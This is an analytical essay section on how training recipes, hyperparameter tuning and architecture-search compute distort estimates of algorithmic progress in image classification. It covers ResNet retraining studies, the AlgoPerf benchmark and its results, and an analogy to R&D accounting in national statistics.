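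MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, raises a related objection. The group found that most of the efficiency gained in training language models over the past decade came from innovations that help more as compute grows, so what looks like algorithmic progress may be partly a result of scaling. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula adds a yearly term and a compute term, with no term for a gain that depends on both. If image classifiers behave the same way, the regression has to divide that gain between the two coefficients.

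The similar results for images and text also confirm each other only weakly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in 2026, argues that three published estimates for language models with halving times of 6 to 8 months, including the one by Ho and colleagues, describe quite different things. The nine-month figure for images and the eight-month figure for text do share a definition, but they also share its weaknesses, and both would overstate the rate of progress if tuning budgets grew in both fields.

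Ho and colleagues recommend experiments over regressions for measuring how much a particular innovation contributes. The same applies to tuning, and the most direct test is to keep a network's design fixed and change only how it is trained.

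## ResNets retrained with better-tuned recipes

ResNet-50 is a good test of training recipes because researchers have used nearly the same design as a baseline since 2015. Its accuracy depends on how it is trained. The original recipe gives 75.3% top-1 accuracy, and PyTorch's standard version gives 76.1%. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, found published results ranging from 75.2% to 79.5%.

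### Three recipes for one network

Wightman and colleagues kept PyTorch's version of the network and looked only for better ways to train it. They published three training recipes of different durations, called A1, A2 and A3. The compute column below is based on 4.1 billion multiply-adds per full-size image, with each multiply-add counted as one operation.

| Recipe | Epochs | Width of training images (pixels) | Final-run compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) | Top-1 accuracy |
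|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 224 | 1.4 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch default | 90 | 224 | 1.4 | 76.1% |
| A3 | 100 | 160 | 0.8 | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 224 | 4.7 | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 224 | 9.4 | 80.4% |

The new recipes replace almost every part of the old one. Batches hold 2,048 images instead of 256, and a different optimiser, LAMB, updates the weights. The learning rate falls smoothly instead of in tenfold steps. RandAugment distorts the images at random, Mixup blends pairs of images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Training then treats each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction, so a blended image can count as both a dog and a car. The two longer recipes also skip random layers during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the images.

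A3 gains two points over PyTorch's default with 43% less compute, so more compute in the final run cannot explain the gain. ResNet-152 scores 78.3% with PyTorch's default recipe and needs 11.6 billion operations per image. If ResNet-152 also trained for 90 epochs, A3 brings ResNet-50 to almost the same accuracy with a fifth of the compute. An estimate with a fixed target of about 78% would then show a five-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency without any new architecture. By comparison, EfficientNet-B0 was 1.8 times as efficient as its best hand-designed rival at AlexNet's accuracy, and a smoother learning-rate schedule alone changed many of Hernandez and Brown's measurements by a factor of two to four.

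Erdil and Besiroglu's curve predicts the gain from each recipe's change in compute. If we subtract that gain, the remaining improvement over PyTorch's default equals about two years of algorithmic progress for each of the three recipes. The recipes came almost six years after the network, so better training of an old design would account for about a third of the algorithmic progress that the curve assigns to that period. Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset could not show this directly because they left out re-implementations of older models.

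Part of the gain comes from methods introduced after 2015, such as RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and LAMB, and part comes from finding settings that make them work well together. When Wightman and colleagues varied only the learning rate and weight decay in their A2 recipe, accuracy ranged from 78.2% to 79.9% within the range of settings they had already found promising.

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, ran a similar experiment on ResNet-200, a deeper ResNet. It scored 79.0% after the standard 90 epochs. They then added one change at a time and extended training to 350 epochs. Changes to training alone raised the score to 82.2%, and two small design changes, both in common use since 2018, raised it to 83.4%.

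Longer training lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network started to overfit, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the last layer, lowered it by another 0.3. Reducing the weight decay then added 1.5 points, the largest gain of any step. Without the other methods for preventing overfitting, the same reduction makes ResNet-200 0.8 points worse, so a developer has to try these settings in combination to find the gain. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In a separate comparison in the paper, scored on held-out training images, it was only 0.2 points when those other methods were used.

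### How much of EfficientNet's lead remained

The new recipes did little to improve EfficientNet's accuracy. With A1, B0 scored 77.0%, down from 77.1% in its original paper, and B4 scored 81.6%, down from 82.9%. Wightman and colleagues had tuned the recipe for ResNet-50 and did not adapt it to other networks. Tan and Le had already trained EfficientNet with a strong recipe, while the ResNet results people compared it with often came from a weak one.

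| ResNet | EfficientNet | Top-1 accuracy | Operations per image (billions) | EfficientNet's advantage in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PyTorch default | B0 | 76.1% and 77.1% | 4.1 and 0.39 | 10.5-fold |
| ResNet-50, A1 | B2 | 80.4% and 80.4% | 4.1 and 1.0 | 4.1-fold |
| ResNet-RS-152 | B4 | 82.8% and 82.9% | 12 and 4.2 | 2.9-fold |
| ResNet-RS-350 | B6 | 84.0% and 84.0% | 35 and 19 | 1.8-fold |

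Bello and colleagues built the ResNet-RS family with their recipe, their two design changes and a new scaling rule. In each of the last three rows, both networks trained for the same number of epochs, so the ratio also applies to final-run compute. In the first row, B0 trained for 350 epochs and ResNet-50 for 90, which cuts B0's advantage in final-run compute to 2.7-fold.

The retrained ResNets still needed roughly two to four times as many operations as EfficientNet, but EfficientNet lost its lead in training time. Bello and colleagues found that ResNet-RS trained 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips at similar accuracy, because EfficientNet moves a lot of data for each operation. Estimates of algorithmic progress are based on operation counts, so they still show EfficientNet ahead.

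When the baseline is stronger, it also takes more training runs to save as much compute as EfficientNet's search used. Training B4 instead of SENet saves that much after two runs. Training B4 instead of ResNet-RS-152 saves much less per run, so it takes six runs of 350 epochs.

The choice of recipe can even reverse a ranking. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, with the same number of epochs and the same batch size. ResNet-50 was more accurate when both networks used its recipe (79.9% to 79.6%), and DeiT-S was more accurate when both used its own (80.4% to 79.2%). Giving both networks the same recipe is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, since the recipe may suit one better.

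### Searched designs against random ones

If recipes matter this much, some of the gains that papers credited to architecture search may come from the training recipes used for the searched networks. One check is to compare the searched networks with networks chosen at random from the same set of designs.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, treated architecture search as a special case of hyperparameter tuning. Their baseline, taken from ordinary tuning practice, trains many random designs for one epoch, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats this up to 300 epochs. They also tried random search with weight sharing. On CIFAR-10, both methods searched the same set of designs as DARTS, a well-known search method that also shares weights.

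| Method | GPU-days | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.55% |

Random search with weight sharing came within 0.2 points of NASNet-A with about one two-hundredth of the GPU-days. Its 2.85% error is the best of six runs, though, which averaged 2.92%. NASNet and AmoebaNet also searched different sets of designs, so we can't tell from the table how much of their small advantage came from the search method. Li and Talwalkar started from DARTS's settings for training the shared weights, and they say it is unclear how much tuning those settings had needed.

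In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random designs from the set the method searched, and trained all the networks with the same recipe. The designs found by search did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from search was 0.69 points.

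They then trained eight random designs with ten different recipes. The most elaborate recipe beat the plainest by more than three points, and they concluded that the recipe often matters far more than the architecture. This conclusion is somewhat overstated, because the elaborate recipe also used a wider network and trained for 1,500 epochs instead of 600. These two changes together take nearly five times as much compute, so some of the three points came from a larger final run.

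Their other experiment explains why search could add so little accuracy. They trained 214 random designs from the DARTS set, which averaged 97.03% accuracy and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. When they replaced the available operations with deliberately poor ones, the average of 56 new designs was only 0.18 percentage points lower. Most of the accuracy came from the networks' overall structure, which people had already designed, and no one counts the compute they used to design it.

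*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* compares its search method, TuNAS, with random search on ImageNet, using three sets of networks sized for phones. The random search sampled designs close to a target speed, trained each for 90 epochs, and then trained the best one in full. TuNAS did better against random search in larger and less carefully prepared sets.

| Set of designs | Possible designs | Best of 50 random designs | TuNAS |
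|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | about 10²¹ | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | about 10²⁸ | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| Based on MobileNetV3 | about 10⁴³ | 73.5% | 75.2% |

TuNAS beat random search by one to two points, even though random search used two to three times as much compute. Search is therefore more useful in a large set of designs, where random choice finds good ones less often, than in a small set that experts have already refined, where almost any design works.

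The TuNAS paper also measured the effect of the training recipe separately from that of the architecture. With its recipe, the accuracy of the hand-designed MobileNetV2 rose from a published 72.0% to 73.3%, while the searched MnasNet-B1 stayed at 74.5%. MnasNet-B1's lead shrank from 2.5 points to 1.2, so about half of it had come from MobileNetV2's weaker training. MnasNet-B1 is also slightly slower.

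The ProxylessNAS search space fixes the number of filters in each layer at values close to those that the much larger MnasNet search found. Replacing these values with simple doubling rules lowered the searched networks' accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points. A search that uses little compute can therefore depend on an earlier one that used much more.

Tuning the search itself also takes compute. Hitting a target speed with MnasNet's reward formula usually took seven searches with different exponents. Tan and Le used a formula of the same form for EfficientNet. If they also needed seven searches, the compute behind B0 would be about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 5.8 × 10¹⁹.

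### Trials behind hand-designed networks

Developers of hand-designed networks also train many candidates, but they rarely say how many. *Show Your Work* (2019) surveyed a sample of published papers, mostly on language processing, and found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values. At most 10% gave the number of trials or the range of values tried. Readers therefore usually cannot tell how much compute it took to find the best values.

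Papers on architecture search usually report the compute used for the search, but Yang and colleagues found that none of the methods they examined reported the time needed to tune the search's own hyperparameters. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 search papers from major conferences and found that none could be reproduced exactly. For two of the papers, they list the tuning of the final networks as undocumented.

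The two ResNet papers disclose more about tuning than most, but neither gives a total for its search. Wightman and colleagues mention "a reasonable amount of grid search" and publish a table of 22 settings for A2, along with the results of 100 repeats with different random seeds. Bello and colleagues do not say how many trials their recipe took. For their scaling rule, they list five widths, seven depths and five image sizes, or 175 combinations at 350 epochs each.

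These disclosures allow a rough comparison with automated search. The table below gives compute in units of one standard 90-epoch ResNet-50 run. The search figures are the estimates from earlier sections.

| Work | Purpose | Equivalent ResNet-50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0's search | Automated search | 41 |
| NASNet's search | Automated search | 180 |
| Zoph and Le's 2016 search | Automated search | 670 |
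| 22 settings for A2, Wightman and colleagues | Tuning a recipe | 73 |
| 100 repeats of A2, Wightman and colleagues | Measuring random variation | 330 |
| Scaling experiments, Bello and colleagues | Finding a scaling rule | 570 to 6,600 |

The upper figure for the scaling experiments assumes that the team trained all 175 combinations, and a few very large networks account for most of that compute. The lower figure leaves out the two greatest widths and the largest image size, but it is still about 14 times the estimated compute for B0's search. Bello and colleagues recommend that others train only a small subset of sizes and argue that skipping the architecture search offsets the compute this takes. The saving may be enough for a small subset, but it does not appear to cover their own experiments.

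Research on training methods can use about as much compute as architecture search. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) ran 250 trials of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which would equal the compute of six searches for EfficientNet-B0 if each trial lasted 90 epochs.

Automated searches were probably still much larger than ordinary manual work. The early Google searches each tried more than 10,000 designs, far more than a small team could plan and interpret by hand. The manual projects in the table are unusual because their purpose was to tune, scale or measure networks thoroughly. They also date from 2021, when compute was cheaper than in 2015. The designers of ResNet probably ran far fewer trials. A person can also stop a run early if it is going badly.

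This argument seems convincing for the 2016 search, since matching it would have taken hundreds of full ResNet-50 runs. It is much weaker for EfficientNet-B0, because a team could use the equivalent of 41 runs in a few months of normal development. The 22 settings that Wightman and colleagues published for a single recipe already took more compute than that. None of these sources counts the trials behind ResNet, SENet or ShuffleNet, so the most important comparison is missing.

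This gap makes it unfair to add only reported search compute to a model's total. If ShuffleNet v2's designers had made about 360 trial runs of 300 epochs each, they would have used as much compute as B0's search did, and B0 would be ahead from its first use. Counting only disclosed searches would favour the network with the less complete record and give developers a reason to report less.

Leaving out development compute for every model treats the models equally, but it counts all the gains from trials as algorithmic progress. Assuming a number of trials for every hand-designed network would be more balanced, but the estimate would then depend on that number. For new comparisons, organisers can avoid guessing by fixing the tuning budget in advance, as *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) does with 20 trials per study.

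## AlgoPerf, a benchmark that charges for tuning

AlgoPerf fixes the tuning budget in advance because earlier speed contests scored competitors on one finished training run, without counting the tuning used to find its recipe.

### Contests that time only the final run

DAWNBench, a Stanford competition that opened in November 2017, ranked entries by the time and the dollar cost of training a network to a set accuracy. According to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), the ImageNet target was 93% top-5 accuracy, and entrants had to submit a description of their method and its accuracy after every epoch. These requirements covered only the submitted run, so a team could make any number of trial runs first.

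MLPerf Training, which grew out of DAWNBench, compares hardware and software systems. In its Closed Division, every entrant trains a network mathematically equivalent to a reference version and may change only certain hyperparameters. After everyone has submitted, an entrant may resubmit with a rival's hyperparameters, provided nothing else changes. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) explains that the organisers did not want to penalise teams that could not run extensive searches. Borrowing improved several entries in the first two rounds. The rule makes sense for comparing systems because every entrant can benefit from the largest tuning budget, but no score includes the compute used for the search.

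The MLPerf organisers also adopted LARS, an optimiser whose inventors had argued that it was necessary for training with very large batches. Other researchers later reached similar speeds on ResNet-50 by properly tuning an older optimiser, Nesterov momentum. Anyone who saw only the early results would have credited LARS with a gain that tuning Nesterov momentum could also have produced.

Final runs in the CIFAR-10 speed records last only seconds. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) keeps DAWNBench's target of 94% accuracy and requires a method's mean accuracy over repeated runs to reach it. The last DAWNBench winner took the equivalent of about 32 seconds on one A100, a GPU from 2020. *CIFAR-10 Airbench* (Jordan, 2024), a code repository for the records, lists a later method that takes 2.59 seconds and 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

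The code for one of the earlier methods sets the learning rate to 11.5, the weight decay to 0.0153 and the training length to 9.9 epochs. Values this specific usually come from many trials. Jordan also measured that method's mean accuracy over 1,000 runs. At about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, those runs together used roughly as much compute as training AlexNet once. A developer could tune a CIFAR-10 recipe with ten thousand runs and use only as much compute as two or three standard ResNet-50 runs on ImageNet.

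The 2024 paper attributes the whole rise in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 80.5% in 2011 to 94% to algorithms rather than to more compute. This is reasonable for the final run, but it doesn't tell us how much compute was used to find the recipe.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a similar contest for language models. Contributors compete to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed error level in the shortest time, using fixed data and eight GPUs. A 2026 analysis of the records, by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated that the FLOP needed at fixed data and model size fell about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. Nearly all of the time saved in the contest came from using fewer operations, while better software contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

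The author warns that contributors over-optimise for the benchmark, and that some gains may come from tricks that work only at one model size, such as a particular learning-rate adjustment. The speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, compared with the 2.85-fold gain predicted from the group's earlier experiments. The author suspects that over-optimisation explains part of the gap. Each record includes its architecture, training curves and running time, which is enough to estimate the compute used by the winning run but not by the attempts before it.

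### Rankings at different tuning budgets

A method that beats another after 100 tuning trials may lose to it after five. *DeepOBS* (2019), a collection of test problems for optimisers, recommends giving every method the same compute budget for tuning, particularly when some have more hyperparameters than others. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2019) argue that a comparison should also measure how easy it is to find good settings. They define an optimiser as an update rule plus a probability distribution for drawing its settings.

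To score an optimiser, they train a network many times with settings drawn from that distribution. They then pick B of the results at random, keep the best one, and repeat this many times. The average of these best results is the performance a user can expect from B trials.

They applied this to nine fairly small tasks, including image classification on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, has four settings. With up to 16 trials, tuning only the learning rate gave better average results on every classification task than tuning all four. With more trials, tuning all four gave better results on CIFAR-100 and one other image dataset. Across all the tasks, variants of stochastic gradient descent, an older method, trailed Adam with only its learning rate tuned by about 20% at small tuning budgets and 10% at large ones.

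Sivaprasad and colleagues designed their study to count tuning, but their scores leave out the work of choosing the distributions, on the ground that others can reuse the distributions. They fitted these distributions to results from the DeepOBS tasks, which also make up nearly all of the test, so their optimisers started with information that a user with a new problem would lack.

### How AlgoPerf works

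AlgoPerf comes from a working group at MLCommons, the organisation that runs MLPerf. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, by Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, describes the first version, which has eight fixed workloads, each with a dataset, a network, a target and a time limit. Two are ImageNet classifiers. The ResNet-50 has a target of 77.4% validation accuracy and a limit of 17.5 hours, and the vision transformer has a target of 77.3% and a limit of 21.5 hours, both on eight V100 GPUs. The other workloads include speech recognition, translation and medical scan reconstruction.

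Entrants may control the weight updates, what the optimiser stores, the selection of training data and the batch size. They may not change the network or add new kinds of data augmentation. They must use the same algorithm for all eight workloads, and may set only the batch size separately for each.

The organisers time each run on standard hardware instead of counting operations, because entrants can redefine what a training step does. Times also depend on software, and before engineers improved the code, the same workload could run up to 60% slower in one programming framework than in another.

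AlgoPerf has two sets of rules. Under external tuning, the entrant supplies a range of values for each hyperparameter, and the ranges must be the same for every workload. The organisers draw 20 combinations, train with each, and record the time of the one that reaches the validation target first. They do this five times and use the median. Under self-tuning, each algorithm gets one run at a time, and any time it spends trying settings counts toward its result. The time limit is three times as long as under external tuning.

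The external tuning rules cap the number of trials but do not add their compute to the score. An algorithm with one good hyperparameter combination among its 20 can therefore score as well as one for which all 20 work. Only the self-tuning rules count tuning time toward the score.

To combine the workloads, the organisers divide each algorithm's time by the fastest time on that workload. If r is this ratio, the score is

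score = average over workloads of max(0, (4 − r) / 3)

which is a simplified form of the integral in the paper. Suppose an algorithm is fastest on one of four workloads, takes 1.5 and 2.5 times as long as the fastest on two others, and misses the target on the last. It earns 1, 0.83, 0.5 and 0, for a score of 0.58. Missing a target costs the same as taking four times as long. Scores can change when another entry joins or leaves, because every ratio depends on the fastest entry.

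### Tuning that stays outside the score

The search space can matter as much as the algorithm. Dahl and colleagues simulated tuning AdamW, a variant of Adam, for 20 trials with each of two plausible sets of ranges. The narrower ranges gave a ResNet-50 error of 23.3%, and the wider ones, which contained the narrower ones, gave 24.3%. Among their baseline entries, NAdamW, another variant, scored 0.85 when the search included a momentum setting and 0.60 when that setting stayed at its default.

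No score includes the work of finding good ranges. Dahl and colleagues built their ranges by trial and error and by consulting published results, and their baseline experiments involved tens of thousands of trials. The rules also let entrants run a compute-intensive search before the competition to find a single default setting, as long as they use it for every workload. Entrants may not look up separate settings found in advance for each workload.

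The argument for this allowance is that a setting that works on eight very different problems will probably work on a ninth, so many users can share the results of one search. As a check, the organisers planned to test entries on altered versions of the workloads, chosen only after the entries were final. An algorithm that failed on an altered version would lose its credit for the original.

Setting the targets also took a lot of compute. For each workload, Dahl and colleagues ran 200 trials of each of four standard algorithms, for up to 75% of the time limit. The ResNet-50 trials took about 3,500 GPU-days in total if each ran that long, more than the search behind NASNet, though on different chips. Entrants benefit from this work because they can see from the targets and time limits what accuracy is achievable and roughly how long training should take.

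### The first competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. The organisers cut the external tuning budget from 20 trials to five, but scoring still took about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines, or some 16,000 GPU-days.

Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning. Adam scales each weight's update separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how weights in the same layer interact. Averaged over the eight workloads, Distributed Shampoo trained about 28% faster than the NAdamW baseline. On the vision transformer, it used 43% of the time limit, while the baseline used 91%.

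Schedule-Free AdamW won under the self-tuning ruleset and was the only entry to beat that ruleset's baseline, with an average speed-up of about 8%. It averages the weights during training, so it doesn't need a planned decline in the learning rate.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also scored the self-tuning winner, Schedule-Free, under the external rules, where it would have come eighth. On the seven workloads that both winners trained successfully, Shampoo was about 24% faster, not counting its other four tuning trials. If each trial took as long as the fastest, Shampoo's first result would use 0.76 × 5 = 3.8 times as much machine time as one Schedule-Free run. Each reuse of the chosen setting saves 24%, so Shampoo would catch up by about the 13th use. Trials that miss the target run until the time limit, so the break-even point is probably later.

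No entry reached the target on every workload. Entries missed the target in 33 of 154 entry-workload combinations under external tuning and in 31 of 84 under self-tuning. The average speed-ups partly hide these failures because a missed target counts as if the algorithm had reached it at the time limit. One entry ranked third in average speed-up although it got a valid score on only four workloads.

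ResNet-50 on ImageNet was the hardest case. Only one external entry, Generalized Adam, reached its target reliably, and no self-tuning entry did. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the search space used to set the target may have suited ResNet-50 unusually well because researchers have studied the network so much. If so, a target based on a long-studied network includes years of tuning that a new method has to match in five trials.

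The altered workloads made little difference to the rankings, and Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend replacing them with one or two additional fixed workloads to save compute and engineering time. They acknowledge that the altered workloads may have discouraged entrants from over-fitting, an effect that cannot be measured from the results.

### The 2026 round

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) reports a second round of self-tuning results, with 13 submissions, newer GPUs and a ninth workload, a language model. The time limit is now only 1.5 times that for external tuning. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, but it reached only six of the nine targets and still missed the one for ResNet-50.

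The second-placed entry was submitted as AdEMAMix, an optimiser that adds a slower-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. Its developers set this feature to phase in over 500,000 steps, but none of the workloads trains for much more than 113,000. The feature therefore never had a meaningful effect, and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW, so its second place was not due to a new algorithm. A version that used the feature properly came twelfth.

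Most self-tuning entries rely on fixed settings chosen in advance, so the ruleset mainly rewards good defaults. To measure how much this hurts performance, Kasimbeg and colleagues tested four algorithms with 100 combinations of settings each. Their score is the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the nine workloads, so higher is better. When a run missed the target, they sometimes extrapolated its progress up to twice the time limit.

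| Algorithm | Settings tuned | Same combination everywhere | Best combination for each workload | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% |

Muon, which also appears in the CIFAR-10 record code, is clearly ahead when each workload has its own settings and slightly behind NAdamW when all workloads share one combination of settings. With five or fewer trials, DiLoCo has the highest expected score, because nearly all of its combinations work reasonably well. Finding the shared combination still took 100 trials on each of nine workloads.

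Muon's ranking also depends on the target. The better of its two entries came sixth, but would have come first if every target had been 12% easier. A speed record at one accuracy on one small dataset is therefore weak evidence that an optimiser is better in general. Kasimbeg and colleagues similarly criticise the NanoGPT contest because entrants can change the optimiser and the network together, and because the runs may be too short to predict results over longer training.

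### A fixed budget for past image classifiers

AlgoPerf holds the networks fixed and compares training algorithms. To re-measure progress in image classification, researchers would instead compare networks, giving AlexNet, ResNet-50, ShuffleNet, EfficientNet and others the same number of trials, search space and target.

The compute would be modest for an easy target. AlgoPerf originally used five sets of 20 tuning runs, or 100 in total. Giving each of the six record-setting networks in the 44-fold estimate 100 runs would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if every run stopped where Hernandez and Brown's did. That is about two-thirds of the estimated compute of EfficientNet-B0's architecture search. Runs that missed the target would add to the total.

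Such a rule would also hold all the networks to the same goal. Researchers who want the highest accuracy tend to train for longer than necessary. Dahl and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with two step budgets, one 20% shorter than the other, and got median errors of 22.7% and 22.6%. Comparing an old network on the longer schedule with a new network on the shorter one could therefore show a 1.25-fold efficiency gain from the schedule alone.

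Choosing the search space would be harder. Ranges written today draw on what researchers have learned since 2012, so AlexNet would get settings its developers did not know about. Shared settings may also favour one network, as the recipes tuned for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S did. When Dahl and colleagues made a small change to the last block of a CIFAR-10 network, the error with Nesterov momentum rose from 3.8% to 7.3%, while the error with AdamW hardly changed. Increasing the learning rate gradually at the start of training removed the problem. A shared recipe without that step would have made the changed network look like a bad design.

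The result would show how efficient each design is when all are tuned equally today, but not how much tuning each one originally received, which older papers seldom report. It would still give a fairer estimate of how much designs have improved than comparing published results.

The count would still exclude architecture search, because EfficientNet-B0 would enter as a finished design, just as ResNet-50 does in AlgoPerf. To include the search, organisers would have to give each competitor only the training images and a compute allowance for both design and tuning. If that allowance equalled 20 standard ResNet-50 runs, the search behind B0 would not fit, because it used the equivalent of about 41. The later FBNetV2 search, which found a slightly better network with the equivalent of about four runs, would fit. The size of the allowance would therefore determine whether machine search counted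 as progress in 2019 or only after the arrival of search methods that needed less compute.

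## Research spending in national accounts and experiment compute in AI laboratories

A fixed allowance for tuning works for new contests, but anyone estimating past progress has to decide how to treat compute that developers have already used. Economists have long faced the same decision about research and development (R&D), because a company's research also uses people and equipment now and improves its products later.

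### Productivity and the research budget

Economists measure productivity growth as the part of output growth that measured inputs leave unexplained:

productivity growth = output growth − Σ (input's share of cost × input's growth)

The remainder is called the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress is usually estimated the same way.

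Ordinary statistics already count a company's researchers as labour and their laboratories as capital, so an economist who credits the residual to research counts the same people and equipment twice. Schankerman (1981), in *The effects of double-counting and expensing on the measured returns to R&D*, showed that the residual then captures only the return to research above what ordinary inputs earn. In American manufacturing after the Second World War, this double-counting made the residual as much as 30% too low. Expensing, which means treating research as a running cost like electricity, lowered the residual further.

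The correction can also matter for individual firms. In *Exploring the relationship between R&D and productivity in French manufacturing firms*, Hall and Mairesse removed research staff and equipment from the ordinary inputs. They argue that, under certain conditions, the measured return to research is then the total return rather than an "excess" return.

National accounts now treat research spending as investment. The System of National Accounts 2008, the international standard for measuring the size of an economy, introduced this treatment, and the United States adopted it in 2013. Research now counts as output in the year a company does it, and it adds to a stock of knowledge that helps produce later output and loses value as ideas become obsolete.

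An invented example shows how much the treatment of research spending matters. A company employs 90 people who make goods and 10 who do research, pays each 1 unit a year and sells goods worth 100 units. The next year it doubles its research staff to 20 and sells goods worth 105 units.

| Treatment | Output growth | Input growth | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers counted as ordinary staff, research as a running cost | 5% | 10% | −5% |
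| Researchers left out | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Research counted as investment | 13.6% | 9.5% | 4.1% |

In the last row, output is sales plus research, and rises from 110 to 125. Inputs are labour and the stock of past research. If that stock starts at 50, loses 15% of its value and gains the 10 units of research from the first year, it grows by 5%. Wages are 100 of the 110 units of income in the first year, so labour has a weight of 0.91 and the research stock has a weight of 0.09.

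The result in the last row depends on how fast research depreciates, which is hard to measure. *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, 2007) reports that most studies assume 15% a year. Hall's own estimates for American manufacturers from 1974 to 2003 were near zero with one method and 20% to 40% with another. In the example, a rate of zero would lower productivity growth to 2.7%, and a rate of 40% would raise it to 6.4%.

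The rows of the table correspond roughly to ways of treating architecture search. OpenAI's tally of large training runs counted every candidate in the 2016 search as training compute, much like the first row, which counts researchers as ordinary staff. Hernandez and Brown left out search compute, much like the second row, which leaves out researchers. Spreading a search's compute over later training runs resembles the last row.

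Schankerman's point about excess returns also applies to EfficientNet-B0. When its compute includes the whole search, B0 falls nearly six points below Erdil and Besiroglu's curve. The search has a negative excess return if only one training run uses the result, because the curve implies that a larger final run would have been a better use of the compute. The search still achieved something, since B0 beat its best hand-designed rival.

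The earlier break-even counts for B0 ignored depreciation. With search included, B0 needs about 160 full training runs to break even with ShuffleNet v2. If the number of runs falls by a fixed percentage each year, the total over all years is the first year's number divided by that percentage. At 15% a year, B0 would need 24 full runs in its first year to reach 160, and at 40% it would need 64. A design that is soon replaced therefore has to become popular quickly to break even.

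### One equation for models and one for algorithms

Investment accounting separates making goods from making knowledge. The equivalent for AI has one equation for a model's performance and another for improvements in algorithms:

performance = f(A × T)

yearly gain in A = θ × A^φ × F(E, L)^λ

In the first equation, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the compute of the final training run, so their product is effective compute. The second equation follows Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). E is experiment compute, L is researchers' labour, and F combines them into a measure of research effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ determines whether progress becomes easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Cunningham and colleagues use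 a more general version that also includes the compute used to run AI systems that help with research.

Search compute belongs in experiment compute (E), and the network it finds raises algorithmic efficiency (A). For EfficientNet-B0, the search adds about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to E, and training the network to AlexNet-level accuracy adds 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to training compute (T). EfficientNet-B0's 1.8-fold advantage over ShuffleNet v2 appears in A. Each quantity enters once, which avoids the double counting that can occur when multiplying OpenAI's compute and efficiency trends. Growing tuning budgets also enter the second equation, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's single regression has to include them in its yearly term.

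Both equations are hard to estimate, even when they are kept separate. The first assumes that one number describes an algorithm's efficiency at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with language models contradict. The second requires data on E, which developers rarely publish. Some models avoid this problem by leaving E out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems taking over AI research, omits experiment compute, although it acknowledges that a shortage could hold back progress.

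### Searches that serve one model

Some searches fit this scheme badly. A team might run a hundred trials to find the learning rate for one network on one private dataset, train the network and never use the setting again. The trials would improve one model, and others would learn nothing from them. On this view, the trials are part of the cost of producing that model, and counting them as research understates that cost.

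National accounting rules partly support this objection. Under them, something is an investment only if producers use it repeatedly for more than a year, and anything used up in making one product is a cost of that product. By that standard, the search for NASNet's cells was an investment because other networks reused the cells, while the hundred trials on a private dataset were a production cost.

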